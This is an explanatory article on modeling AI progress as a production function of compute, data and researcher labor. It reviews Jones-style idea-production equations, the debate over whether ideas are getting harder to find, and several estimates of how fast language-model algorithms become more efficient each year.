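# Modeling AI progress as a production function of compute, data and researcher labor

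## What does it mean to say that AI progress is produced from inputs?

Economists describe a farm or a factory with a production function, an equation that takes the amounts of the inputs, such as land, labor and fertilizer, and gives the amount of output, such as tonnes of wheat. Recently, some economists and forecasters have described progress in artificial intelligence (AI) in the same way, with more capable AI systems as the output and computing power, data and researchers' work as the inputs. Since people can at least try to count these inputs, they can use this approach to explain the pace of AI progress so far and to estimate what would happen if one of the inputs grew faster or ran short.

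The production approach also covers new algorithms, which here means methods for building or training AI systems. It assumes that researchers develop better algorithms at a rate that depends on their effort and on the computing power they have for experiments, though a new algorithm can seem like an insight whose timing no one controls. Critics reply that the most important ideas are rare and that more inputs do not bring them sooner.

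### Compute, data and labor

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, a developer runs it through a large body of text, and at each word a program adjusts the parameters to make the model a little more likely to predict that word correctly. The computing work this takes is usually called "compute" and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as the multiplication of two numbers.

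Data is the material the model learns from. It is hard to separate from compute because the compute for a training run grows with the size of both the dataset and the model, as *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) points out. Research labor is the work of the researchers and engineers who design the methods and run the tests. Some authors also count the work of AI systems that do the same tasks.

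Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training compute is used to train a given model. Experimental compute is used for research runs that do not directly produce a released model, such as small trial versions, comparisons of a new method with an old one, and runs that fail. Inference compute is used to run models after training, whether they answer customers' questions or write code for the developer's own researchers.

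Experiments can use far more compute than final training runs. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. They cite similar ratios for Chinese companies, but found no data on how much inference compute laboratories devote to research.

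### Algorithmic efficiency, effective compute and elasticity

A better algorithm lets a developer reach the same result with less compute. Algorithmic efficiency, usually written *A*, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, so *A* doubles when the compute needed halves. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple version of this measure, based on how much training it takes to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, at predicting text. By their figure, better algorithms cut that amount by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 per year.

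Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer trains a new model with 4 times the compute of the last one, and its researchers have made training 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 12. The new model should be about as capable as one trained by the old methods with 12 times the compute.

Forecasters like effective compute because it puts hardware and software on one scale. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses it as the core input. The paper argues that few other factors predict AI progress as well, but acknowledges that this choice leaves out limits such as the availability of data. The estimates used in such models are imprecise. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown calculated in 2020 that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu, writing for the research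 institute Epoch AI, later called their own estimate consistent with that one, but it ranged from 4 to 25 months.

The multiplication also assumes that a gain in efficiency is worth the same in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt this. It estimates, partly by extrapolation, that two changes could account for most of the algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One is the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, and the other is a new rule for dividing a training budget between model size and data. Both improve efficiency more as training compute grows. As a result, Cunningham and colleagues report, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models. A developer with a small budget will overstate its effective compute if it multiplies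 by the larger number.

The remaining term is elasticity, the percentage change in output from a one percent change in one input while the others stay fixed. Douglas and Verstyuk model AI research output as compute raised to the power α times labor raised to the power 1 − α, times a productivity factor. Each exponent is the elasticity of output with respect to that input. They infer α from wages rather than fitting it to the history of AI. Standard theory implies that when firms choose their inputs well and pay competitive prices, the share of revenue that goes to wages equals the exponent on labor. That share is about 80% in American research and development organizations, which gives an α of 0.2. One percent more compute then yields about 0.2% more research output.

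The small exponent would explain why AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years for decades, while computing resources doubled about every two. Compute doubles five times in ten years, and five times 0.2 is one doubling of output. This agreement depends largely on the choice of output. An index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from machine-learning benchmarks (standard tests of performance) doubled every two and a half to three years. They suggest that AI's share of all computing has been rising, whereas their model holds it constant. The wage share is also a problem, because it comes from research organizations in general. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing large AI models. By the same reasoning, the exponent for compute and the other non-labor inputs would be nearer two-thirds than one-fifth.

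### Two claims that are easy to merge

The statement that AI progress is produced from inputs can mean two things. The scaling claim is that an AI system's capability rises predictably with training compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. The idea-production claim is that algorithmic efficiency is itself produced from researchers' labor and experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a separate production function for each, one for capabilities and one for improvements in algorithms.

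Someone can accept that 12 times the effective compute gives a predictably better model without accepting that algorithmic progress is produced from inputs. They might think that the factor of 3 from better algorithms arrives by luck, or simply with the passage of time. This disagreement matters when compute runs short. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows 4 times and efficiency 3 times, and that a shortage of chips or money then cuts the growth of all compute, including experimental compute, to 2 times, or one doubling a year instead of two. If algorithms improve on their own schedule, effective compute still grows 2 × 3 = 6 times. If efficiency depends on experimental compute so closely that its growth slows in proportion, efficiency grows only about 1.7 times and effective compute about 3.5 times.

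The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. An appendix adds human researchers, whose growth need not slow when compute growth does, but a rough calculation shows that this reduces the loss in time-horizon growth only from 50% to about 45%. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes both research compute and labor from the start. Authors who agree that algorithmic progress is produced from inputs can therefore still disagree about what the inputs are and how they combine.

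The evidence for the two claims also differs in kind. Researchers can test the scaling claim by training a series of models with different amounts of compute and measuring each one. Nobody can rerun ten years of AI research with half the researchers, so evidence for the idea-production claim has to come from history, where compute, staff and money have all risen together and success attracts more of each.

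### The older picture and the origins of the new one

For a long time, the usual view of technical progress gave inputs a much smaller role. In the economist Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, technology improves, but nothing in the model causes it to. Histories of AI similarly describe the "AI winters", from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 into the 1990s, as periods when the field supposedly stalled until someone had better ideas. On this view, a forecaster can learn little about when the next advance will come by counting computers and researchers.

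Douglas and Verstyuk report that the AI winters do not look like outliers in their data. This is weak evidence against the older picture, since their series have only one data point per decade before 2000, and a six-year slump could easily fall between two points. The winters are also hard to use as evidence for either side, because funding, which is an input, fell along with the supply of ideas.

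The alternative comes from the economics of innovation. Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*, compared two ways of studying what research contributes. Historians of particular inventions learn a great deal, but they tend to pick famous successes, and it is never clear what their findings imply for research in general. The production function approach relates all productivity growth to all research spending, but this means "abandoning the interesting detail of specific events". Griliches treated the state of technical knowledge as a result of present and past research spending, with a separate weight for each year. In a footnote he also mentioned the possibility of an annual "knowledge production function", in which new knowledge depends on that year's research and on existing knowledge.

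Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth around such an equation. In his model, the rate at which researchers produce new designs is proportional to both the skilled labor in research and the stock of existing designs. Existing designs keep contributing because knowledge does not wear out or get used up. Romer argued that an engineer today may have the same years of schooling as one a century ago, but can draw on every design problem solved in between. He assumed that this advantage does not fade as the stock grows, but acknowledged that theory could not settle whether it does.

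Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) studied that question with data in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, modeling growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. Tamay Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis applied this approach to machine learning. According to Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the thesis measured research effort by the number of different authors publishing in a subfield, such as computer vision, and compared it with progress on benchmarks. Effort rose about tenfold, but the rate of progress did not visibly speed up. Taken alone, that result fits the idea-production claim if each improvement is harder to find than the last, but it would fit equally well if additional researchers made no difference.

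AI researchers had meanwhile formed their own view about inputs, best known from Rich Sutton's short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computation had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In chess, a program relying on massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Go followed the same pattern two decades later, and speech recognition and computer vision had similar histories.

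Writers who model AI progress often cite Sutton's essay, and *GATE* quotes it at the start of its case for effective compute. The essay supports something close to the scaling claim, but Sutton says little about how researchers find the methods that exploit computation. In his account of games and speech, computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". The idea-production claim is an attempt to explain how researchers find such means.

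### Why single ideas can stay unpredictable

The idea-production claim concerns the average rate at which improvements accumulate over many projects and several years. It does not imply that anyone could have foreseen the Transformer or could name the next design of equal importance. Romer wrote that uncertainty is plainly important for individual discoveries and over short periods, but he left it out because he judged it not crucial to a first analysis of the aggregate. Griliches included a term in his equation for unmeasured influences on knowledge.

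One large idea can still show up in the total. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied an equation derived from Romer's to software, including Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved since 2013. They measured how much less computation later versions need to reach the same playing strength. Efficiency rises fairly steadily until 2020, when it jumps because the developers introduced neural networks. To account for this, Erdil and colleagues used random processes that allow for sudden jumps as well as steady drift. This method can fit the 2020 jump after the fact, but it can't predict when the next one will come. The more of a field's progress comes from jumps this large, the less a smooth relation between inputs and output helps a forecaster.

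In the same paper, Erdil and colleagues argue that researchers should not rely on a measure of research input unless it explains the record of progress better than the assumption that inputs have no effect. They report that often none of the available measures passes this test, partly because it is hard to decide what to count. For chess programs, an economist could count the few people who work on the leading engines, or every researcher who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow count may grow many times faster than the broad one, so the choice between them can determine how productive the research appears to be.

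## How does research effort turn into better algorithms in the model?

To treat new algorithms as a product, a model needs a rule that turns research effort into gains in algorithmic efficiency. Economists who model AI progress usually take this rule from Charles Jones, a growth economist. In Romer's theory and others of its time, an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and keep growing faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialized economies contradicts this prediction, and he proposed a modified equation that fits the record. Applied to AI, it reads:

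dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithmic efficiency, *A*, improves at a given moment. *F* is research effort, one number that combines researchers' labor with the compute they use for experiments. θ (theta) is a constant that converts units of effort into units of efficiency. The argument depends mostly on the two exponents, λ and φ.

λ (lambda) describes what happens when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of improvement. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only about 41% faster, perhaps because two teams run the same experiment without knowing it. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", and a survey of estimates from outside AI that Erdil and colleagues cite found it to be fairly strong.

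φ (phi) describes how the efficiency that researchers have already reached affects the next gain. Earlier work can help, since new methods build on old ones, and it can hurt, since earlier researchers have already taken the easy gains. If φ is 0, the two effects cancel, and a year of constant effort adds the same amount to *A* whether *A* stands at 1 or at 100. If φ lies between 0 and 1, the yearly addition grows as *A* grows, but less than in proportion, so the percentage growth rate still falls. At exactly 1, constant effort produces constant percentage growth, as in Romer's model. Above 1, growth speeds up even if effort never rises. In the simplest model that Cunningham and colleagues present, where only people do research, this last case is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

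Notation varies between authors. Cunningham and colleagues write 1 − β where the equation above has φ. Erdil and colleagues, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, use the same β but divide both sides by *A*, which makes the left side a growth rate. In these works, a β of 0.2 corresponds to a φ of 0.8. Most authors assume that the exponents stay constant as the field develops, but Cunningham and colleagues do not, and they point out that an acceleration at one time need not last.

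### Steady growth and the return to research

Dividing the equation by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A = θ · F^λ / A^(1−φ)

When φ is below 1, rising effort pushes the growth rate up and rising efficiency pulls it down. The growth rate holds steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means that λ times the growth rate of effort must equal (1 − φ) times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives the return to research, *r*:

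growth rate of A = r × growth rate of F, where r = λ/(1−φ)

If *r* is 1 and effort triples every year, efficiency also triples every year. If *r* is 0.5, the same growth in effort multiplies efficiency by about 1.7 (the square root of 3) every year.

This balance corrects itself. If efficiency grows faster than *r* times the growth rate of effort, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top and efficiency growth slows. The reverse happens if efficiency grows more slowly. Because the correction takes time, the simplest way to measure *r* works only near the steady state. This method, which Erdil and colleagues call "naive", divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort.

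Suppose λ and φ are both 0.5, so that *r* is 1, and effort has long been tripling every year. The logarithmic growth rate of effort then halves, so effort grows by a factor of 1.7 a year. One year later, efficiency is still growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, because its growth rate adjusts gradually. Dividing efficiency's logarithmic growth rate by that of effort at that point would give an *r* of about 1.6 rather than the true value of 1.

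### When effort stops growing

The return to research describes what happens while effort keeps growing at its usual pace. A forecaster cannot use it to predict what happens if that growth stops, for example because chips or money run short.

Suppose again that efficiency and effort both triple every year, so *r* is 1, and that developers then hold effort at a fixed level. Choose units so that *A* is 1 at the moment of the freeze. The growth rate at that moment, *g*, is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10, which is what tripling every year amounts to as a continuous rate. Since effort no longer changes, θ · F^λ is a constant, and it must equal *g*, because A^φ is 1 at the start. The equation shrinks to dA/dt = g · A^φ. Dividing by A^φ and integrating shows that A^(1−φ) rises in a straight line, by (1−φ) · g every year. Solving for *A* gives:

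A(t) = (1 + (1−φ) · g · t)^(1/(1−φ))

The table shows the results of this formula for three pairs of exponents. All three pairs have an *r* of 1, so they produced the same growth while effort was still tripling.

| Years after the freeze | φ = 0, λ = 1 | φ = 0.5, λ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9, λ = 0.1 | Effort keeps tripling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.3 | 9 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 17 | 27 |
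| 4 | 5.4 | 10 | 38 | 81 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 14 | 80 | 243 |

If research effort is frozen and φ is 0, the growth rate of efficiency halves within 11 months, because past progress doesn't help and the earlier exponential growth came entirely from growing effort. After five years, efficiency is 6.5 times its level at the freeze. With φ at 0.9, each gain makes the next one almost proportionally larger, so the growth rate takes about nine years to halve and efficiency rises to 80 times its starting level in five years.

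Data from a period of steady growth cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because they determine only *r*. To separate φ from λ, a researcher needs data from a time when effort sped up or slowed down, and cutbacks in AI research have been rare since deep learning took off. If *r* is 1 and λ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the equation allows any five-year gain from 6.5 times up to almost 243 times. A forecast of what a compute shortage would do to algorithms therefore depends on an assumption about φ, even if the forecaster doesn't state it.

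### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

Whether φ is below 1 is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence comes from outside AI. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research productivity, or growth per researcher, falls steeply almost everywhere they looked, whereas in Romer's model it stays constant. They calculated the "effective" number of researchers by dividing research spending by researchers' wages.

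Their most famous case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. An essay in the magazine Asterisk recounts how yields of major American crops rose by a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research on them grew 6- to 24-fold, depending on the crop. Across the American economy, research effort has risen 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

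These cases differ more than the shared headline suggests. Dividing the growth rate of output by the growth rate of effort gives a rough value of *r* for each case. Doubling output once more then requires multiplying effort by 2 to the power 1/*r*. The value for the economy comes from Bloom and colleagues, as quoted by Epoch AI, and the other values follow from the growth figures above.

| Output | Return to research (r) | Rise in effort for each doubling |
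|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | about 5 | 1.14 times |
| Crop yields | 0.2 to 0.3 | 8 to 40 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | 0.32 | about 9 times |

In chip making, each doubling of density took only about 14% more researchers. Research productivity still fell by about 7% a year, because in steady growth it has to fall exactly as fast as effort rises, whatever the value of φ. The drop is therefore a poor guide to how severe diminishing returns are. A better measure is how much output grows as researchers are added, and in semiconductors it grew a great deal. Forecasters therefore can't simply apply the economy-wide finding that ideas get harder to find to AI. Epoch AI's estimate of these returns for chess software, about 0.83, is well above the figure for the economy.

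A 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, mentioned on the blog Nintil, applies the same method outside the United States, and its results point in the same direction.

### Why progress can look smooth when each step is harder

Progress under Moore's law was nearly perfectly exponential, even though research productivity in the field fell the whole time. A simple model of search shows how both can happen.

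If each experiment draws one algorithm at random from all the possible ones, and only a draw better than every earlier one counts as progress, then after 100 draws the chance that the next one is the best so far is 1 in 101. After 1,000 draws it is 1 in 1,001. A laboratory that runs the same number of experiments every year will therefore find improvements less and less often. But if the total number of experiments triples every year, the expected number of improvements stays at about 1.1 a year indefinitely, because each improvement takes about three times as many experiments as it did a year before and the laboratory runs three times as many.

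For this to produce exponential growth, each new record must also beat the old one by about the same percentage on average, and that depends on how common very good ideas are. In 1997, the economist Samuel Kortum built a growth model on random draws and argued that exponential growth requires a Pareto distribution, in which outstanding ideas are rare but keep turning up as the search goes on. Jones reached exponential growth without that assumption in a 2023 paper, which he summarizes in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. New ideas are often combinations of old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows explosively as the stock of ideas grows. With so many candidates to draw from, even a distribution in which outstanding ideas are extremely scarce gives exponential growth.

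Smooth growth of this kind lasts only as long as the inputs grow. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population indefinitely, so in Jones's 1995 model the economy's long-run growth rate depends on population growth. A country can exceed that rate for a while by moving a larger share of its people into research. In a 2022 review, Jones argued that American growth had exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years, partly because research took up a rising share of the economy, and that growth could slow markedly once these temporary sources run out. AI developers have likewise increased their staff and compute much faster than the population or the wider economy has grown, which cannot go on forever. If the Jones equation holds, today's smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency is not evidence that the trend would continue once that increase ends.

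### Objections to the evidence

Critics have questioned how Bloom and colleagues measured both sides of the equation. The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) object in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that the method divides each year's productivity growth by the number of researchers in that same year. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that pays off over many years and then wears out, so part of today's growth comes from work done long ago. This delay affects the measured level of research productivity more than its trend. If research takes 20 years to pay off and the number of researchers grows by 5% a year, there are about 2.7 times as many researchers today as when the work behind today's growth was done, and the method understates their productivity by that factor. The factor is the same every year, so the measured decline over time doesn't change. A delay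 changes the trend only when the growth rate of research changes. The wearing out of knowledge is a separate problem, because the Jones equation has no term for it.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the Washington research group's website, raises another objection by questioning the expectation of a constant *percentage* gain per researcher. In the frozen-effort example with φ at 0.5, the same effort adds 1.4 units of efficiency in the first year and 3.8 in the fifth, so ideas get harder to find only in percentage terms. For AI, though, the percentage measure has a practical meaning, because a 10% gain in efficiency is equivalent to 10% more training compute at any level. Erdil and colleagues offer a general test, which is that the equation suits whichever measure of output should eventually grow exponentially when inputs do. In some fields, that may be the logarithm of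 the obvious measure.

Research inputs are also hard to measure. When many companies compete for researchers, wages rise, so spending can double without doubling the amount of research. Dividing by wages corrects for part of this, but Erdil and colleagues note that the extra people a company hires may be less productive than average. If so, the research effort behind Moore's law rose less than 18-fold, and the simple ratio underestimates *r*. Bloom and colleagues dropped many candidate cases because they could not match inputs to outputs. For example, they left out the falling price of light because it depended on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to count all the research behind them.

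### Ideas or growth?

The most direct challenge comes from Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from productivity growth. Fort and colleagues instead built a panel of all American firms' patenting over 45 years and studied separately how research spending turns into patents and how patents turn into growth.

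Fort and colleagues found no decline in the first step, from research to patents. Patents per unit of research input have risen on average, and the elasticity of patents with respect to research has stayed flat or gone up. According to the *Asterisk* essay, the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by about 50% since 1977, though the ratio varies so much that the rise is uncertain. To check whether newer patents are more trivial, Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones, a sign that other inventors built on them. Firms now produce three times as many of these per research dollar as in 1977.

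On the second step, firms whose patenting grows faster still see faster growth in labor productivity, and this relationship has been fairly steady. The growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined. The *Asterisk* essay attributes this to markets. It cites research showing that less productive firms have gained market share from more productive ones, which lowers the average even when every firm innovates as well as before. The stock market also values the average new patent less than it used to. According to the essay, nobody has a clear explanation for why markets have become worse at rewarding better firms.

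Patents are an unreliable measure of ideas because, as Erdil and colleagues warn, a change in patent law can alter the number of patents with no change in research. The finding also does not by itself establish the conclusion in the title. If each researcher produces a constant number of patents, and each patent adds a fixed amount to productivity, then φ is 0. Keeping percentage growth constant would still take ever more researchers, as Bloom and colleagues claim. The patent counts contradict this claim only if each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Weak markets also cannot easily explain Moore's law, since transistor density is a property of the chips and does not depend on which firms win customers.

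The dispute does affect the figure of 0.32 for the whole economy, but economists disagree about whether that figure is too high or too low. If worsening markets have held productivity down, ideas improved faster than the productivity figures suggest, and the true return to research is above 0.32. But Jones attributes some of past American growth to better use of people's talents, as many women and Black men entered professions that had been closed to them. If so, some of the growth credited to research came from elsewhere, and the return is below 0.32. The two accounts concern different kinds of misallocation, so both could be partly right.

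Algorithmic efficiency avoids much of this problem because a researcher can measure it by training a model and counting the FLOPs, whether or not anyone ever buys the better algorithm.

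## How fast are AI algorithms improving, and how is that measured?

Researchers can measure algorithmic efficiency directly by training one model with an old method and another with a new method until both perform equally well, then comparing the FLOPs used. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did this for image recognition. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 published models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, had fallen 44-fold.

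Even with this simple method, the result depends on the target. Early models could reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little, but a hard target might take those models almost unlimited compute, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. Algorithmic progress in language models is also hard to measure because the largest training runs cost too much to repeat and companies keep many of their methods private. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns in their model.

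Most researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, the way economists estimate total factor productivity. Economists take the growth in a country's output, subtract the part that additional workers and machines explain, and credit the rest to better technology. AI researchers take the growth in capability, subtract the part that additional training compute explains, and credit the rest, called the residual, to better algorithms. In both cases, the residual also includes any other influences and measurement errors.

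### Calculating the residual

No single benchmark can track capability for long, because models soon score close to 100% on it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and its successor GPT-5 scores 2.65.

Next they estimated what compute does on its own. Meta released its Llama models in families, each with several sizes that share the same methods and data, so differences within a family come mainly from compute. On average over three families, the score rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 0.39 for a tenfold increase. After subtracting this effect, Ho and colleagues found that the scores of the leading models still rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing by 0.168 converts that leftover gain back into compute:

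yearly gain in A = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given score falls to about a sixth each year. The division also makes the result sensitive to how much the score rises. With the Llama 2 family alone, where the score rises by 0.20 instead of 0.168, algorithms become about 4 times as efficient each year. With Llama 3.1, where it rises by 0.12, they become about 20 times as efficient. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Including the statistical error in each family, their range runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

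*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* follows the same logic with the time horizon as the measure of capability:

growth rate of A = (growth rate of time horizon / ε) − growth rate of training compute

Here ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, which the paper puts at 0.454. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, its continuous growth rate is 1.19 a year, so effective compute has to grow at a continuous rate of 1.19 / 0.454 = 2.62, or a factor of about 14 a year. The paper attributes a factor of about 3.5 to algorithms, which leaves about 3.9 for training compute. With everything else unchanged, the factor for algorithms would be about 7.7 a year if the elasticity were 0.35, and 1.9 if it were 0.6. The elasticity is estimated from only two model families, and the paper's interval for the result runs from about 2 to 37.

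The most widely cited estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They fitted one equation to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The equation starts from a known scaling law, in which a model's prediction error, or loss, falls as the model gets more parameters (*N*) and more training data (*D*). The researchers then let both quantities become more effective with the year of publication, *Y*:

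loss = a / (N · e^(mY))^p + b / (D · e^(nY))^q

The rates *m* and *n* measure how quickly better algorithms raise the value of each parameter and each word of data. Training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, so better algorithms raise effective compute at a rate of *m* + *n*. Ho and colleagues could not estimate *m* and *n* precisely on their own, because fits with a higher value for one had a lower value for the other, but the sum was more stable. At the estimated sum, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a gain of a little under 3 times a year. They tried about 90 variants of the equation, and the ten that predicted best gave a median halving time of 7.8 months.

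### What else the residual contains

The residual includes anything that raises capability but is missing from the compute count, such as better data. The 2024 study could not separate gains from algorithms using data more efficiently from gains due to better data. Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 and 2025 studies, suspects that data accounts for most of the measured gain, as he writes in Epoch AI's newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

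Post-training compute can also be mistaken for algorithmic progress. After pretraining, the main run on a large body of text, developers train a model further, for instance on tasks with answers that a program can check. Few companies publish how much compute this takes. If a developer's post-training compute grows in one year from almost nothing to the size of its pretraining run, and an outside researcher counts only pretraining, the residual doubles even if no method has improved.

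Estimates based on a model's training compute can also omit other compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger BERT with 3% of its training compute, but that 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT. The 2025 study excluded distilled models for this reason. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use additional inference compute, and a residual based on training compute alone counts the resulting gain as an improvement in training.

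Errors in the compute estimates affect the growth rate only if they change over time. Overstating every model's compute by a factor of two, for example, leaves the rate the same. But when two models come out close together, a small error in their compute can produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is an improvement of 5 to the power 12 a year, or about 244 million times, according to the Epoch AI essay.

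Longer inputs also helped, because language models predict text better when they can see more of what came before. By a rough calculation in the 2024 study, the yearly reduction in loss from longer inputs may have been 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised a deeper problem. The 2024 study treats all models from the same date as having equally good algorithms, but some laboratories have better methods than others, and this may affect how much compute they choose to use. If laboratories with better methods train smaller models, those models perform well for their compute, so the study underestimates the effect of compute and the residual is too large. If they train larger models, the study attributes some of the gains from their algorithms to compute, and the residual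 is too small.

In a summary of *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill reports that selection bias distorted the estimate of progress by a factor of up to 4 in a simple simulation. He also found weak evidence that the 2024 estimate is 9 times too high. In an essay, Ho interprets this as a growth rate up to 9 times slower, which would reduce a gain of 3 times a year to about 1.13 times.

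One way to check the residual is to add up the effects of known inventions. The 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain when extended from 2014 to 2023, though no comparison in the dataset shows a gain that large. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that three common improvements, tested on a small version of GPT-2, together cut compute by a factor of about 3.5.

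*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a broader set of tests, in which all the changes together, including the move from the LSTM to the Transformer, cut compute by a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate effects, because some improvements overlap. With estimates from other studies included, known inventions explain a gain of less than 100 times in small models. Closing most of the remaining gap requires assuming that some inventions help more at large scale.

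### Comparing the estimates

The estimates in the table differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, while the time-horizon and combined-benchmark estimates come from tests of finished models and so also include some of the gains from post-training.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly other developers can match a capability level that the leaders have already reached. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. For each level on a benchmark index, the paper tracks the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction in compute per year, and an average with subjective weights gives a 60-fold reduction.

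Catch-up progress can be faster because followers can learn from the leaders' published methods or train on their models' outputs. The method also uses only the most efficient models. When the 2025 study likewise tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, its estimate rose from 6 times a year to 9. Compute figures may also be unreliable for companies that publish little, but the author replied in the discussion of the full post that several capability levels without those companies' models still show gains of 16 to 26 times a year.

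| Estimate | What counts as capability | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of software tasks | 3.5 | 2 to 37 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined score on 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI essay (2026) | Ho's judgment, counting all training compute | 10 | 2 to 50 |
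| MIRI | Benchmark index, catch-up only, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Time to train to GPT-2's loss, 2019–2026 | 2.5 | not given |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. Those for the 2024 study and the time-horizon estimate are statistical intervals. A later recalculation of the 2024 study's interval with updated data gave 1.5 to 64. The range for Ho's essay expresses his own uncertainty, and the MIRI range accompanies a forecast of 20 times for the following year.

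The GPT-2 figure comes from the 700-fold fall in training time and involves no residual. Because the target is fixed, the figure doesn't require an estimate of how compute affects capability. But it leaves out gains from post-training and improvements that matter only for larger models. And a fall in training time equals a fall in compute only if the hardware stays the same.

Several estimates seem to agree on algorithms improving about 3 or 4 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the 2024 study with a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a study of AI prices that found about 3. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because prices reflect the cost of running models as well as training them, and Amodei's figure is a guess rather than a measurement. Ho's case for "several times per year" relies on different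 methods giving similar results, and he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

### Where the smooth trend comes from

Charts of algorithmic efficiency usually show a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but researchers mostly assumed that line before they looked at the data. In the 2024 study, *m* and *n* are constants, so the equation gives one steady rate whatever happened in individual years. The time-horizon estimate assumes that the time horizon and compute each grow at a constant rate, so the difference between the two rates is also constant.

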